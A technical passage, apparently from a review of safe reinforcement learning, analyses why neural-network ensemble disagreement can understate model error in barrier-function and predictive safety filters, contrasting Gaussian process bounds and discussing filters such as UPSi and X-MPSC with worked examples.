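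The pendulum test violates the method's assumption that the effect of the action is known. The starting model overstates both the mass and the length of the pendulum by 40%. The effect of a torque is proportional to 1/(ml²), so the model understates it by a factor of 1.4³, or about 2.7. The resulting error depends on the torque, but the Gaussian process learns an error d(x) that depends only on the state, so no interval for d(x) covers it, although the pendulum stayed safe in the test.

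Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues (2020), in *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics*, learn the drift and the effect of the action together. They write the rate of change of the state as F(x) times the vector (1, u) and put a Gaussian process prior on the whole matrix F. For each action, the left side of the barrier condition then has a normal distribution, whose standard deviation depends on u. The filter requires

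mean − c · (standard deviation) ≥ ζ,

where c is the normal quantile for the chosen probability, 1.64 for 95% and 2.33 for 99%. This is the square-root margin from the wall example with the uncertain motor, except that it also includes the correlation between the errors in drift and motor. If no action meets this condition, Dhiman and colleagues suggest handing control to a human or collecting more data.

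The extra margin ζ protects the system between two updates of the action. If the dynamics have Lipschitz constant L, the decay term of the barrier condition has Lipschitz constant A, the gradient of h has size at most G, and the state moves at speed v, then the same action remains safe for

τ = (1/L) ln(1 + Lζ/((L + A)Gv)).

With L = 2, A = G = v = 1 and ζ = 0.1, that is 0.032 seconds.

Dhiman and colleagues' probability means something different from Chowdhury and Gopalan's. It holds on average over systems drawn from the prior, and it covers only one interval between updates. If each interval has up to a 1% chance of failure, those chances add up to 100% over 100 intervals, so the sum gives no guarantee. Dhiman and colleagues leave a version for a fixed, unknown system to future work.

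### What a network has in place of the premises

In a Gaussian process, the kernel fixes a class of functions before any data arrive. In a neural network, the class depends on the architecture, the scale of the random starting weights, the optimiser and the length of training, and nobody can write it down. Training also changes the network's features, so two inputs with similar features at first may end up with very different ones. A Bayesian neural network has an explicit prior on its weights, but the prior this implies on functions has no usable formula at ordinary widths.

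B must bound the norm of the true dynamics f. The size of a network's weights cannot replace it, because f has no weights and many different weight settings give the same function. Even with a kernel, data cannot confirm B. Exact measurements give a lower limit on the norm, √(yᵀK⁻¹y), but no upper limit, because f could have a sharp bump between two measured points. The designer has to justify B from knowledge of the machine, and with a network it isn't clear which quantity to bound.

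The assumption about noise concerns the machine and its sensors, so it is as plausible for a neural network as for a Gaussian process. It fails for both if the noise has a persistent part, such as an unmeasured load. But there is no formula for computing an ensemble's safe margin from R.

The theorem also needs the exact μₙ and σₙ, which a Gaussian process computes by inverting a matrix. Bayesian neural networks only approximate their posterior, often badly between clusters of data, and an ordinary ensemble is not designed to compute one. In the proof, Bσ(x) always covers the error because, without noise, σ(x) is zero only if the data determine the value at x of every function in the class. But five networks can agree exactly at a point where all five are wrong, and then no multiple of their spread covers the error.

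### The fixed multiplier

A defender of ensembles can reply that control engineers rarely use the theorem's factor either, but replacing it with a constant forfeits every guarantee that rests on the theorem. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) makes this point about a series of control papers that use a constant because the rigorous factor is very conservative and γₙ is hard to evaluate.

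Gaussian process bounds can be much wider than necessary. *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2021) compares intervals for a function whose norm is at most a known value B. In a test with a high noise level, the average width was 1,090 for the Gaussian process bound and 20 for the tightest bound that the same assumptions allow when the noise is strictly bounded. Doubling the assumed B nearly doubled the first width but raised the second only to 24. *Practical Global and Local Bounds in Gaussian Process Regression via Chaining* (2025) also reports narrower intervals than earlier methods. Its intervals covered over 99% of test points, which is a weaker result than covering all inputs at once.

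Fiedler and colleagues shrink the factor by replacing γₙ, a worst case over all possible measurements, with a quantity computed from the actual ones:

k = B + R√(ln det(K + λ'I) + 2 ln(1/δ)), where λ' is the larger of λ and 1.

With a squared-exponential kernel, 50 measurements, B = 2 and R = 0.5, the factor rose from 4.2 at δ = 0.1 to 4.9 at δ = 0.0001. The bound contained the true function in every test, across 50 random functions with 10,000 data sets each.

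As printed, however, the theorem allows any positive λ, which cannot be right. With a single measurement at x, κ(x, x) = 1 and λ = 0.0001, σ(x) is 0.01, k is 3.15 for δ = 0.1, and the interval is ±0.03 around a mean that almost equals the measurement. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 0.5, this interval contains the true value about 5% of the time instead of at least 90%. The theorem is sound for λ ≥ 1, which is the case Chowdhury and Gopalan prove. For a smaller λ, the noise term needs a factor of 1/√λ and the determinant becomes det(I + K/λ). Engineers usually set λ to the noise variance, which is 0.25 here and would make the corrected factor for δ = 0.1 at least 6.4 instead of 4.2.

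Fiedler and colleagues also tested what happens when the kernel is wrong. As they had proved, assuming too short a length-scale did no harm. When they assumed a length-scale of 0.5 and the true one was 0.2, the bound failed more often than δ allows. This happened for 2 of 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 of 50 at δ = 0.0001, but only when they generated the test functions in a particular way, not in the usual way. Their robust version of the bound, which allows for a wrong kernel, contained every function, but its intervals were about 95 wide on average. A function with norm at most 2 in such a kernel never exceeds 2 in absolute value, so these intervals are uninformative.

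Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, treat the length-scale as unknown. They compute a range that contains it with high probability and use the σ computed with the shortest length-scale in that range. They assume that f is a draw from a Gaussian process whose length-scale comes from a known prior. Their guarantee multiplies σ by a factor that contains the term 2‖y‖/σ_noise, where ‖y‖ is the norm of the measurement vector and σ_noise is the noise level. For 100 measurements of size 1 with noise of 0.1, this term alone is 200. In their experiments they therefore use a multiplier of √2, or about 1.4, which they describe as common in safety-critical work.

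With this multiplier, the ordinary interval missed 97% to 98% of test points on data from a robot arm with 21 inputs, while the version from Capone and colleagues missed 1% to 8%. A normal distribution would have put about 16% outside. The ordinary Gaussian process used the length-scales that maximised the likelihood of the data, which can be too long. Part of the miss rate may arise because Capone and colleagues compare noisy measurements with an interval meant for the noise-free function. On a data set of house prices, both methods missed more test points when they had more training data, which is what this comparison would produce.

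A Gaussian process filter with k = 2 and a fitted kernel is no more certified than an ensemble filter with k = 2. Its designer still knows which assumptions would make the margin valid, and that a shorter length-scale and a larger norm bound B are the cautious choices. The designer of an ensemble doesn't know which assumptions would be enough, and can't reliably make the margin more cautious by adding or widening networks.

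### Very wide networks and randomised priors

The theorem might apply if an ensemble approximated a Gaussian process. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) examine this idea in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, using a simplified network with D random, fixed features, in which only the last layer trains. D exceeds the number of data points N, so every member fits the data exactly. They prove that the average of infinitely many such members equals a single infinitely wide model, which is the kernel regression μ from the noise-free argument above. The variance across members is then the expected squared difference between one finite network and the infinitely wide one. It measures how much the prediction would change if the network were wider, not how much it would change with more data.

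In one special case the two are connected. If the features are Gaussian, Dern and colleagues give the variance across members as

σ(x)² ‖μ‖² / (D − N − 1),

where ‖μ‖ is the norm of the fitted function. The spread is then proportional to the Gaussian process's σ. To reproduce the margin Bσ(x), a designer would have to multiply the spread by

k = (B/‖μ‖) √(D − N − 1).

B is at least ‖μ‖, so k is at least 13.9 for N = 6 and D = 200, the sizes in one of Dern and colleagues' experiments. With D = 10,007, k is at least 100. As networks get wider, they agree more closely but the error of their average stays the same, so a fixed k of 2 or 3 gives a shrinking margin.

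Features in real networks are not Gaussian. A unit that outputs max(0, ω·x) has only as many unknowns as x has components, so its values at enough training points determine its value everywhere. The independence assumed in the simple formula therefore no longer holds, and the ratio of spread to σ varies with x. In an experiment with six data points and 200 such features, the spread and σ curves differed substantially. The spread still falls to zero at the data, so it carries some information, but no single k converts it into the Gaussian process margin.

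These proofs cover ensembles in which only the last layer of each network is trained and every member is trained on the same data. Bootstrapping, which Chua and colleagues use in their ensembles, adds a source of disagreement that the theory does not cover. Dern and colleagues' experiments with fully trained networks compared predictions but did not compare spreads.

Randomised priors solve part of the problem. The designer adds a fixed random function to each network and trains the network so that their sum fits the data. Away from the data, the random functions keep the ensemble members apart even when the networks are very wide. If the model is linear in its trainable weights, the random functions are drawn from the prior, and each member trains on targets with its own random noise, then every member is an exact sample from the posterior. The spread then estimates σ instead of the effect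 of width. But this result requires features that stay fixed during training, and the features of ordinary networks change. It also does not provide B, so k is still unknown.

### Worst-case bounds for special networks

Another approach drops the spread and derives an error bound from how fast the true function can change. *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks* (Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh, 2025) assumes bounded noise and a known Lipschitz constant L for the true function. If the network has the same constant, its error at x is at most 2L times the distance to the nearest training point, plus the noise bound and the network's misfit at that training point. The paper's formula leaves out the misfit, which is zero only if the network fits the data exactly. For the wall, with L = 0.02 and one exact measurement at 0.8, the bound at 0.9 is 2 × 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.004, the same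 margin the Gaussian process gave with ℓ = 0.5.

This simple bound grows quickly in the gaps between data, so Ataei and colleagues build a network that allows a tighter one. Each input variable goes through its own small network, whose weights they rescale during training to cap its Lipschitz constant. The sum of these networks' outputs goes through splines, which are piecewise polynomials with a classical formula for the error between the points where their values are fixed. The total bound is the spline error plus the first stage's error times the Lipschitz constant of the splines.

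The guarantee requires a correct L for the whole function and constants for the two stages, and Ataei and colleagues simply give each stage √L. In practice they estimate L from the training data. Without noise, the slope between two data points can never exceed the true constant, so such an estimate can only err by being too small, which can invalidate the guarantee.

The first stage also measures distance one variable at a time, and the nearest values may come from different training points. Suppose a cart's training data includes slow driving near the wall and fast driving far from it. For a fast cart near the wall, the speed and the position each have close matches in the data, so the first term is close to zero. Only the spline term can then reflect that the combination is new.

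On a simple cosine curve, the bound contained the true function at every test point, while a ten-member ensemble's three-standard-deviation intervals did not widen consistently away from the data. Ataei and colleagues also used the bound in a barrier filter for a simulated car that had to reach a goal among other cars with unknown behaviour, and the average collision rate fell from 1.8% to 1.1%. Because the bound is worst-case, the remaining collisions mean that an assumption behind it failed or that the filter had no safe action left.

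### Calibration as an assumption

Many papers, including those by Luo and Ma and by Wang, Borquez and Bansal, skip these questions and assume that the model's intervals are correct. Cheng and colleagues write that their framework works with any model that provides quantifiable uncertainty bounds, and name neural networks with dropout as an example. Dropout does provide an uncertainty estimate, but no theorem guarantees that this estimate bounds the model's error. The proofs in these papers are valid if the intervals are correct, which is the hard part to establish.

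*Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani, 2026) learns a policy by deep reinforcement learning but uses kernels for the safety guarantee. Its algorithm computes the barrier function from the same exploration data with kernel embeddings, which represent the distribution of the next state without a neural network. The barrier function bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state, and the bound improves as the agent explores. When a proposed action would break the barrier condition, the algorithm replaces it with a safe one.

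## How disagreement falls short of the error and a violation follows

No theorem guarantees that a neural network's error stays within kσ, and the filter protects the true system only where it does. Ensembles tend to disagree more where their error is larger, but in several common situations the error is large and the members hardly disagree.

### Errors that all the networks share

Disagreement can reveal only errors that depend on what differs between the networks, such as their starting weights. An error from something they have in common shifts all their predictions together and leaves the spread unchanged.

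A missing input has this effect. Suppose the point at the wall is a cart that sometimes carries a load, and nobody recorded when. At x = 0.9 the drift is 0.017 with the load and 0.005 without it, and half of the recorded transitions come from each case. With enough data, all five networks minimise squared error by predicting the average, 0.011. Their disagreement shrinks towards zero, while the loaded cart drifts 0.006 further than predicted at every step. More data of the same kind would not help. The predicted noise would be about 0.006, the right size, but the error lasts for the whole trip instead of varying randomly from step to step.

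A shared architecture can do the same. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, examined the ensemble of the Robotic World Model, a neural simulator of a four-legged robot. Its five members are small output heads on one large recurrent network, the trunk, so each member shares 89% of its parameters with the others. If the trunk loses information about the robot's state, no head can recover it, and the loss itself does not make the heads' predictions differ. Singh also trained five complete networks separately, which halved the ratio of error to spread in predictions 100 steps ahead. However, those networks had 3.5 times as many parameters in total, and Singh could not confirm a gain at equal size.

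Separate training does not guarantee variety either. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members can converge to highly correlated solutions, whose spread is narrow even if their shared prediction is inaccurate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026) prove that their filter's predicted sets contain every state the true system can reach if the model's bias is negligible wherever its uncertainty is low. They expect this assumption to hold if the networks have enough capacity. More capacity does not help with the unrecorded load, because the data do not include it.

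Margins built on predicted noise can fail through a shared loss function. The Robotic World Model's code draws a sample from the Gaussian that a network predicts and penalises the squared distance between this sample and the true next state. For a mean μ, a noise level s and a true value y, that penalty averages

(μ − y)² + s²,

which is smallest at s = 0 however noisy the system is. On artificial data with known noise, Singh found that this loss drove the predicted noise to 22 times below the true level, while the usual likelihood gave almost the right level.

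CAPSULE has a milder version of the problem. The loss in Narava and colleagues' paper has log s² where the Gaussian likelihood has ½ log s². For a single state variable, this loss is smallest when s² is half the mean squared error, so s comes out 29% too small. If the code follows the formula, a scaling factor of 2 is effectively 1.4.

### Agreement in extrapolation

Networks can also agree where there is no training data. A network whose units output max(0, a) is a piecewise linear function of its input, so it continues in a straight line far enough from the data. Ensemble members fit the same data near the edge of the recorded region and have similar slopes there, so their lines stay close together beyond it.

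In the wall example, suppose the records end at x = 0.8, where the drift is 0.010 and rising gently. The five networks continue the trend and predict drifts between 0.009 and 0.013 at x = 0.9. If the floor drops away sharply after 0.85, the true drift at 0.9 could be 0.030, which the networks could not have predicted from the records.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports this behaviour on a function that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. At distances outside the training range, an ordinary ensemble had an error of 2.42 even though its members nearly agreed, because they all extrapolated linearly in the same direction. An ensemble with circular symmetry built in stayed accurate at new angles, which the symmetry covers, but its error at new distances, which the symmetry does not cover, was 4.88.

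Bounded units can produce the same agreement in another way. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) tested networks that predict the energy of arrangements of carbon atoms. When the researchers compressed the carbon far beyond the training data, the spread shrank where it should have grown, in every type of ensemble they tried, possibly because the units' outputs saturate far from the data. Such a spread can indicate that extrapolation has begun but not how far it has gone.

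### Many data, but for other actions

An agent can know a place well without having tried a particular action there. In the version of the wall where the motor's strength is uncertain, x' = x + (0.1 + b)u + d, suppose the agent has been at x = 0.9 thousands of times but always backed away at u = −0.2. The records then determine only the total movement per step, say −0.009. A model with b = 0 and d = 0.011 and a model with b = 0.03 and d = 0.017 both fit them exactly.

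If the second model is the true one and all five networks have learned the first, their disagreement is close to zero and the filter permits u = 0.090. The point then moves by 0.0287 instead of the predicted 0.020, and h falls to 0.0713, below the required 0.080. Networks that start from small weights could plausibly all learn a small b. They could also divide the movement between b and d in different ways, and then they would disagree about u = 0.090 and the margin would widen as intended. The outcome depends on training details that the designer rarely controls. In CAPSULE, the margin cannot widen for an untried action because the noise level depends only on the state.

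Learned simulators can get the effects of actions wrong even when they represent the current state well. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, started a simulated running robot from the same state with different actions and compared the change in its speed after five steps with the change each model predicted. Three models represented the current speed accurately but predicted the effects of actions less accurately than a prediction of no effect would have. Five models of another type did better but still missed most of the effect. All eight work on compressed states learned from images. A network that receives measured positions and speeds has an easier task, so errors in a typical barrier filter may not be this large.

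### A system that has changed

The ensemble's spread depends only on the state, the action and the trained weights. A worn motor or a wet floor changes none of these, so the filter applies the same margin at x = 0.9 as before. Old records also delay the correction when the networks are retrained. If training pools 10,000 old transitions with a drift of 0.011 and 100 new ones with a drift of 0.030, the average is 0.0112, and networks whose inputs don't distinguish old transitions from new ones will agree on about that value.

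Many methods assume this case does not occur. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026), which uses camera images to calibrate a robot's predictions, assumes that ice is equally slippery on every map. The small car of Xiao and colleagues avoids part of the problem by estimating friction and load as it drives and feeding the estimates to its networks.

### Measured spread and measured error

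Singh's study is the most direct measurement of the gap between disagreement and error in a model of a real robot. Singh used ten 20-second episodes of recorded states and actions from the four-legged ANYmal D, at 50 steps per second, for a total of 10,000 steps. Singh tested the published model and also rebuilt it from the papers' descriptions to keep some episodes out of training. The table compares the squared error one step ahead with the squared error that the ensemble's spread implies.

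| Ensemble of five | Squared error relative to squared spread | Typical error, in units of σ | Test trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published model, shared trunk | 174 | 13 | 20 |
| Rebuilt model, shared trunk | 7.6 | 2.8 | 4 |
| Rebuilt model, trained separately | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4 |

An ensemble with a correct spread would have a 1 in the second column. In the published model, the true value lay within one σ of the mean in 16% of cases, compared with 68% for a normal distribution. The spread would have to be 6.6 times larger to reach 68%. The true value would therefore fall outside a 3σ margin in at least 32% of the predictions for single state variables, though some of those errors would be in the harmless direction.

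Disagreement predicted the order of the errors much better than their size. Its rank correlation with error was 0.83 one step ahead and 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 means that the two always rise together. Disagreement could therefore show which of two states had the less reliable prediction, but a filter needs the size of the error, because the margin is a distance.

Disagreement understated the error even more over longer predictions. At 100 steps, the published model's one-σ coverage fell to 4.6%, largely because its code feeds the average of the five predictions back to every member at each step, so their differences never build up. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026), which studies the same model, found that even the separately trained networks remained far too confident at this range.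 A filter that checks one step from a measured state avoids the widening gap over longer predictions, but not the one-step gap in the table.

These figures come from one robot with one gait. Nobody knows which data the published model was trained on, and the rebuilt models' one-step results are based on four trajectories from two episodes. Singh did not train a policy, so the study measures errors on recorded actions, not on actions that an optimiser chose using the model.

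Vakalis compared the disagreement among five models trained from different starting weights with their error. The rank correlation was 0.678 when the actions came from a trained policy but 0.027 when they were random, which made disagreement practically useless for telling good predictions from bad ones under random actions. The correlation fell both when the starting situation moved away from the policy's usual ones and when only the later actions did. Vakalis cites Ovadia and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that uncertainty estimates become less reliable when the data shift, and Lu and colleagues, who found in 2022 that penalties based on disagreement track the true model error inconsistently.

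In simulators that predict in a compressed state space, disagreement can fall while the error grows. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) ran 50-step predictions on four simulated robots and compared the predicted body positions with those from the true simulator under the same actions. From unfamiliar starting states, disagreement began high and soon dropped to its usual level, but the predicted and true positions kept drifting apart. The predictions had moved back towards familiar regions of the compressed space, where the networks agree, but the robot itself would not have gone there. The models also predicted too much reward. Berger and colleagues chose the unfamiliar starting states for their high disagreement, so the experiment could not include states where the networks were wrong together from the start.

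Disagreement is also a poor measure of danger. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) simulated a robot that had to cross an arena with eight fixed and four moving obstacles. A planner minimised the distance to the goal plus a penalty. With no penalty, 26% of episodes ended in a collision. Penalising disagreement raised this to 34%, while penalising closeness to the nearest object, as a simulated laser scanner would measure it, lowered it to 1%.

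With 200 episodes per setting, the eight-point rise is under two standard errors if the runs are independent. This is weak evidence that the penalty did harm, but it clearly did not help. The robot's model was uncertain where the scanner's view was ambiguous, which was mostly away from obstacles. A barrier filter is less exposed to this problem because h already measures the distance to the danger, and the spread only sets the margin.

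### The policy moves to where the model errs

The average error on recorded data understates the error at the actions a trained policy takes. Training raises the reward the model predicts, and it can do this equally well by finding good actions or actions whose results the model overestimates. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a slightly wrong model can become dangerously wrong when an agent optimises against it.

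The effect appears even when the spread is correct. Suppose twenty parallel lanes lead to the wall, all with a true drift of 0.011 at x = 0.9. The model's errors in predicted drift are independent across lanes and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.0014, and the ensemble reports exactly this σ. With k = 2, the margin has a 2.3% chance of failing to cover the harmful error in a randomly chosen lane.

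A policy that earns reward for speed will choose the lane with the lowest predicted drift, because the filter permits the highest speed there. Here that is the lane where the model underestimates the drift most. The margin fails in that lane if it fails in any of the twenty, so the probability of failure is 1 − 0.977²⁰, or about 37%. With a hundred lanes it is 90%. Real lanes would also differ in their true drift, so part of the chosen lane's advantage would be real. If the true drifts vary as much as the errors do, the probability for twenty lanes falls to about 20%, which is still nearly nine times the rate for a random lane.

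More data corrects the underestimate only after the shortfall has occurred, because the agent has to drive in the chosen lane to learn that the drift there is stronger than predicted. The next policy then picks the lane with the largest remaining underestimate.

Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2026), in *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful*, express the same problem as a bound on reward. The true return of a policy is at least its predicted return minus a constant C, which grows with

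Σₜ γᵗ Σₖ≤ₜ (largest model error at step k).

The outer sum runs over the steps of the prediction, and γ discounts later rewards. The formula uses the largest error over every state and action where the agent uses the model, rather than the average error on test data, because a policy could spend all its time where the error is largest. If this maximum is the same at every step and γ = 1, the double sum for steps 0 to 10 is 66 times the one-step error.

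This fits evidence, cited in the survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), that a model's accuracy one step ahead need not go with good control. In Wang's experiments, an ensemble had a lower prediction error over ten steps than a single network (0.898 against 1.470), but the planner using the ensemble collided in 38% of episodes, against 14% with the single network. Wang did not test whether the planner had exploited errors in the ensemble, so the comparison shows only that a lower average error did not bring safer plans.

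### Four steps to the wall

For the wall, the networks predict a drift of 0.011 at x = 0.9 with σ = 0.0014, but the true drift could be 0.030 if the floor drops away beyond the data. The error would then be 0.019, or 13.4σ, close to the 13σ error of the published robot model. With k = 2, the margin would cover 0.0028 of the 0.019, leaving a shortfall of 0.0162.

If the error and the spread stay constant and the agent always moves towards the wall as fast as the filter permits, each step gives h(x') = 0.8 h(x) − 0.0162.

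| Step | h before | Largest permitted action | Predicted h after | True h after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.062 | 0.083 | 0.064 |
| 2 | 0.064 | −0.011 | 0.054 | 0.035 |
| 3 | 0.035 | −0.069 | 0.031 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.012 | −0.115 | 0.012 | −0.007 |

The point crosses the wall on the fourth step, after 0.4 seconds. From the second step on, the filter steers it away from the wall, but too slowly to overcome the drift. The test passes every time because the h computed from the model is always above the required value.

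The usual factors make little difference. After four steps, h is −0.015 without a margin and −0.003 with k = 3, so the point passes the wall on the same step in all three cases. A factor of 3.7 would delay this by one step, and keeping the point inside permanently takes a factor of at least 13.4.

The error is observable from the first step, when the point lands 0.019 beyond the prediction. But an agent that refits its model only after each batch of transitions does not use this evidence in time.

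### How far outside the system can go

A shortfall that never exceeds some ε limits how far the system can leave the safe set. At every step, the true system then satisfies

h(x') ≥ (1 − α) h(x) − ε.

Add ε/α to both sides. Since ε/α − ε = (1 − α) ε/α, the result is

h(x') + ε/α ≥ (1 − α) (h(x) + ε/α).

This is the original barrier condition for the function h + ε/α. By the same induction, if h + ε/α starts nonnegative, it stays nonnegative, so h never falls below −ε/α. At the wall this limit is −0.0162/0.2, or about −0.081, and the point approaches x = 1.081 without passing it.

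Cheng and colleagues proved the result for the slack in their filter, and the algebra is the same for a shortfall due to model error. Control theorists call the continuous-time counterpart input-to-state safety, which *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) develops for systems under bounded disturbances. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) shows how a designer can control how fast the guaranteed set grows with the disturbance. In its pendulum example, how far h can fall below zero depends on the square of the disturbance and on a function the designer chooses.

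The limit makes the failure less serious if the boundary h = 0 lies some way before the real danger. With the boundary at 1 and a limit of −0.081, the point would stop short of a physical wall at 1.1 but crash into one at exactly 1. To leave enough room, a designer has to know ε, the part of the error that the margin failed to cover.

Isolated errors are much less serious than persistent ones. A single shortfall of 0.0162 takes the system out of the safe set only if h was already below 0.0162/0.8, or 0.020. From h = 0.1, h would fall to 0.064, and the filter would then apply the full condition from the measured position. Shared errors do the most damage because they persist, as when the unrecorded load stays on the cart or the floor stays wet.

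The proof also needs the bound on the shortfall to hold everywhere in the larger set, including the states with h between −ε/α and 0. Cheng and colleagues state this condition in their lemma. An agent with a working filter collects little data from those states, so the model is probably less accurate there than inside the safe set. A larger error there raises ε, which lowers the limit −ε/α.

The motor must also be strong enough. To hold the point at 1.081 against a drift of 0.030 per step, the filter must command u = −0.30. If the motor can only reach −0.20, the point still moves forward by 0.010 at every step. The condition then fails by more than the model error, and the total shortfall keeps growing as the point moves outwards, so no fixed ε bounds it.

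## Excluding regions where the networks disagree

The filters described so far keep the system further from the boundary as the networks' disagreement grows. The designer can instead set a threshold on disagreement, and the filter then rejects any combination of state and action that exceeds it. Below the threshold, the filter treats the model as accurate and adds no margin for disagreement.

The two uses give opposite results in the wall example. Let the spread be 0.0014 at x = 0.9, beside the wall, and 0.02 at x = 0.2, which the agent has rarely visited. The mean drift is 0.011 at both points, α is 0.2, and the motor cannot exceed u = 1.

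| Rule | x = 0.9, spread 0.0014 | x = 0.2, spread 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of 2σ | u up to 0.062 | full speed |
| Threshold of 0.005 | u up to 0.090 | off limits |

The margin slows the point beside the wall and has no effect at 0.2, where the wall is far away. The threshold has no effect beside the wall, so if the drift at 0.9 is really 0.013, it leaves a shortfall of 0.002. It does exclude 0.2, although the point could not reach the wall from there in one step even if the drift were ten times stronger than predicted.

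Excluding that state makes sense for a filter that plans many steps ahead, because an error of 0.04 per step adds up to 0.4 over ten steps, half the distance to the wall. A threshold can also work with a less accurate estimate of the error's size than a margin can. In the robot model that Singh examined, disagreement ranked the errors well but understated their typical size by a factor of 13. A good ranking is enough to find the worst regions, but the designer still has to know how large the errors just below the threshold are.

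The edge of the excluded region then acts as a second wall. A heavy cart moving fast toward this edge cannot stop immediately, so the filter has to intervene before the cart reaches it.

### UPSi's certain set

The Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filter (UPSi) of Frauenknecht and colleagues combines a threshold with look-ahead and has no barrier function. At each step it searches for a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal. Every predicted state must meet the constraints, and the last one must lie in a terminal set, a region where some controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The machine carries out the first action, and the search starts again from the next measured state.

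UPSi first merges the networks' predictions. For one state variable, with means μᵢ and predicted noise levels sᵢ, the merged noise level s̄ and mean μ̄ are

1/s̄² = average of 1/sᵢ²,

μ̄ = s̄² × average of μᵢ/sᵢ².

A network that predicts little noise therefore counts for more. The disagreement σ² is the average of (μᵢ − μ̄)², and UPSi computes the ratio

G = s̄² / (s̄² + σ²),

which is the share of predicted noise in the total variance. G is 1 if the networks agree exactly and approaches 0 as they diverge. The certain set contains the states and actions for which G, averaged over the state variables, is at least a threshold ξ.

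With ξ = 0.9, the disagreement can be at most a third of the predicted noise, and with ξ = 0.7 at most 65% of it. At x = 0.5, where the air is gusty, G is 0.9998. At x = 0.9, where the noise is 0.0005 and the disagreement 0.0014, G is 0.11, so UPSi would exclude that point. If the air at 0.9 were as gusty as at 0.5, the same five drift predictions would give G = 0.89 and pass a threshold of 0.7. The test compares the disagreement with the noise because a disagreement much smaller than the noise hardly changes the distribution of next states. If the system has no randomness, however, s̄ is only the networks' typical error on their training data, and the ratio compares one kind of model error with another.

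Averaging over state variables weakens the test for larger systems. On a drone with 12 state variables, the networks could disagree without limit about one variable and agree about the other 11, and the average would still be 11/12, or 0.92. That passes a threshold of 0.9 even if the uncertain variable is the tilt angle that the filter is supposed to limit.

### Tubes built from predicted noise

Within the certain set, UPSi predicts a tube, which is a region around the planned path that should contain every state the real system can reach. The path follows the merged mean. For one state variable, the half-width r of the tube starts at zero and grows by

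r' = |F| r + √ε s̄ + e.

F is the factor by which a deviation from the path grows in one step, after a feedback controller has corrected part of it. The constant ε limits the noise to √ε standard deviations, and e bounds the error from treating the dynamics as linear inside the tube. The formula has no term for disagreement.

The gusts have a noise level of 0.004, and √ε = 2.58 covers 99% of a normal distribution, so the half-width after one step is 0.0103. Without feedback, F is 1 and the half-width reaches 0.103 after ten steps. With feedback that halves each deviation, the half-width never exceeds 0.021.

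The theorem states that the tube contains every reachable state. The proof is by induction, like the one for the barrier condition. If the state is in the tube at one step, then for any noise within its limit, the next state is in the tube at the next step. The theorem's premises hold only inside the certain set, so the filter also has to keep the whole tube there, not just the planned path. It does this by raising the required ratio by an amount that depends on the tube's width and on how fast the ratio can change. Frauenknecht and colleagues also prove that if the first plan meets all the constraints, a plan that meets them exists at every later step. This result needs further premises, including that the tube never gets wider when the filter replans.

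Disagreement does not widen the tube, but the threshold relates the tube's width to it. In the certain set, s̄ is at least √(ξ/(1 − ξ)) times σ. For one state variable with ξ = 0.9 and √ε = 2.58, the half-width after one step is therefore at least 7.7σ. All of this width is available to absorb model error if the system has no randomness, but noise can take up all of it in a random system.

### Agreement as a premise

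The theorem assumes smooth dynamics with known constants. It also assumes that, inside the certain set, the merged mean equals the true mean and every network's predicted noise is at least the true noise. Because the certain set is defined by the networks' agreement, the assumption about the mean amounts to saying that the merged prediction is correct wherever the networks nearly agree. This is another form of the earlier methods' calibration assumption. Luo and Ma needed the true next state to lie among the predictions everywhere, whereas UPSi needs an exact mean, but only where the spread is small.

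The predicted mean cannot be exact in practice, since the networks may still differ by up to a third of the noise within the certain set. A small bias does no harm if the predicted noise exceeds the true noise by enough to cover it. If the predicted noise is exactly right, any bias can push the system out of the tube when the noise is at its limit.

The assumption about noise has to hold for each network because UPSi gives more weight to networks that predict less noise. Suppose four networks correctly predict a noise level of 0.004 and a fifth predicts 0.0004. The merged level s̄ is then 0.0009, and the fifth network has 96% of the weight in the mean. The tube shrinks to less than a quarter of its proper width. The smaller s̄ also lowers G, which makes the threshold stricter, but this excludes the state only if the networks' means differ enough.

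Frauenknecht and colleagues write that a suitable starting value for the variance can enforce the noise assumption. They tested the tube on a simulated cart-pole with five networks trained on 30,000 runs, and all 100,000 simulated trajectories stayed inside it. The test used the true noise limit and smoothness constants and assumed that the model was in its certain set. It confirms that the tube is wide enough when the assumptions hold, but doesn't show how often they hold during learning.

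### X-MPSC, an earlier filter without a threshold

UPSi's main competitor is X-MPSC, which Gronauer, Haider and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*. X-MPSC builds a separate tube for each network from that network's own predicted noise, rather than merging the networks, and every tube has to meet the constraints. Disagreement works as a margin, as in the worst-network rule, because diverging paths are harder to fit inside the constraints.

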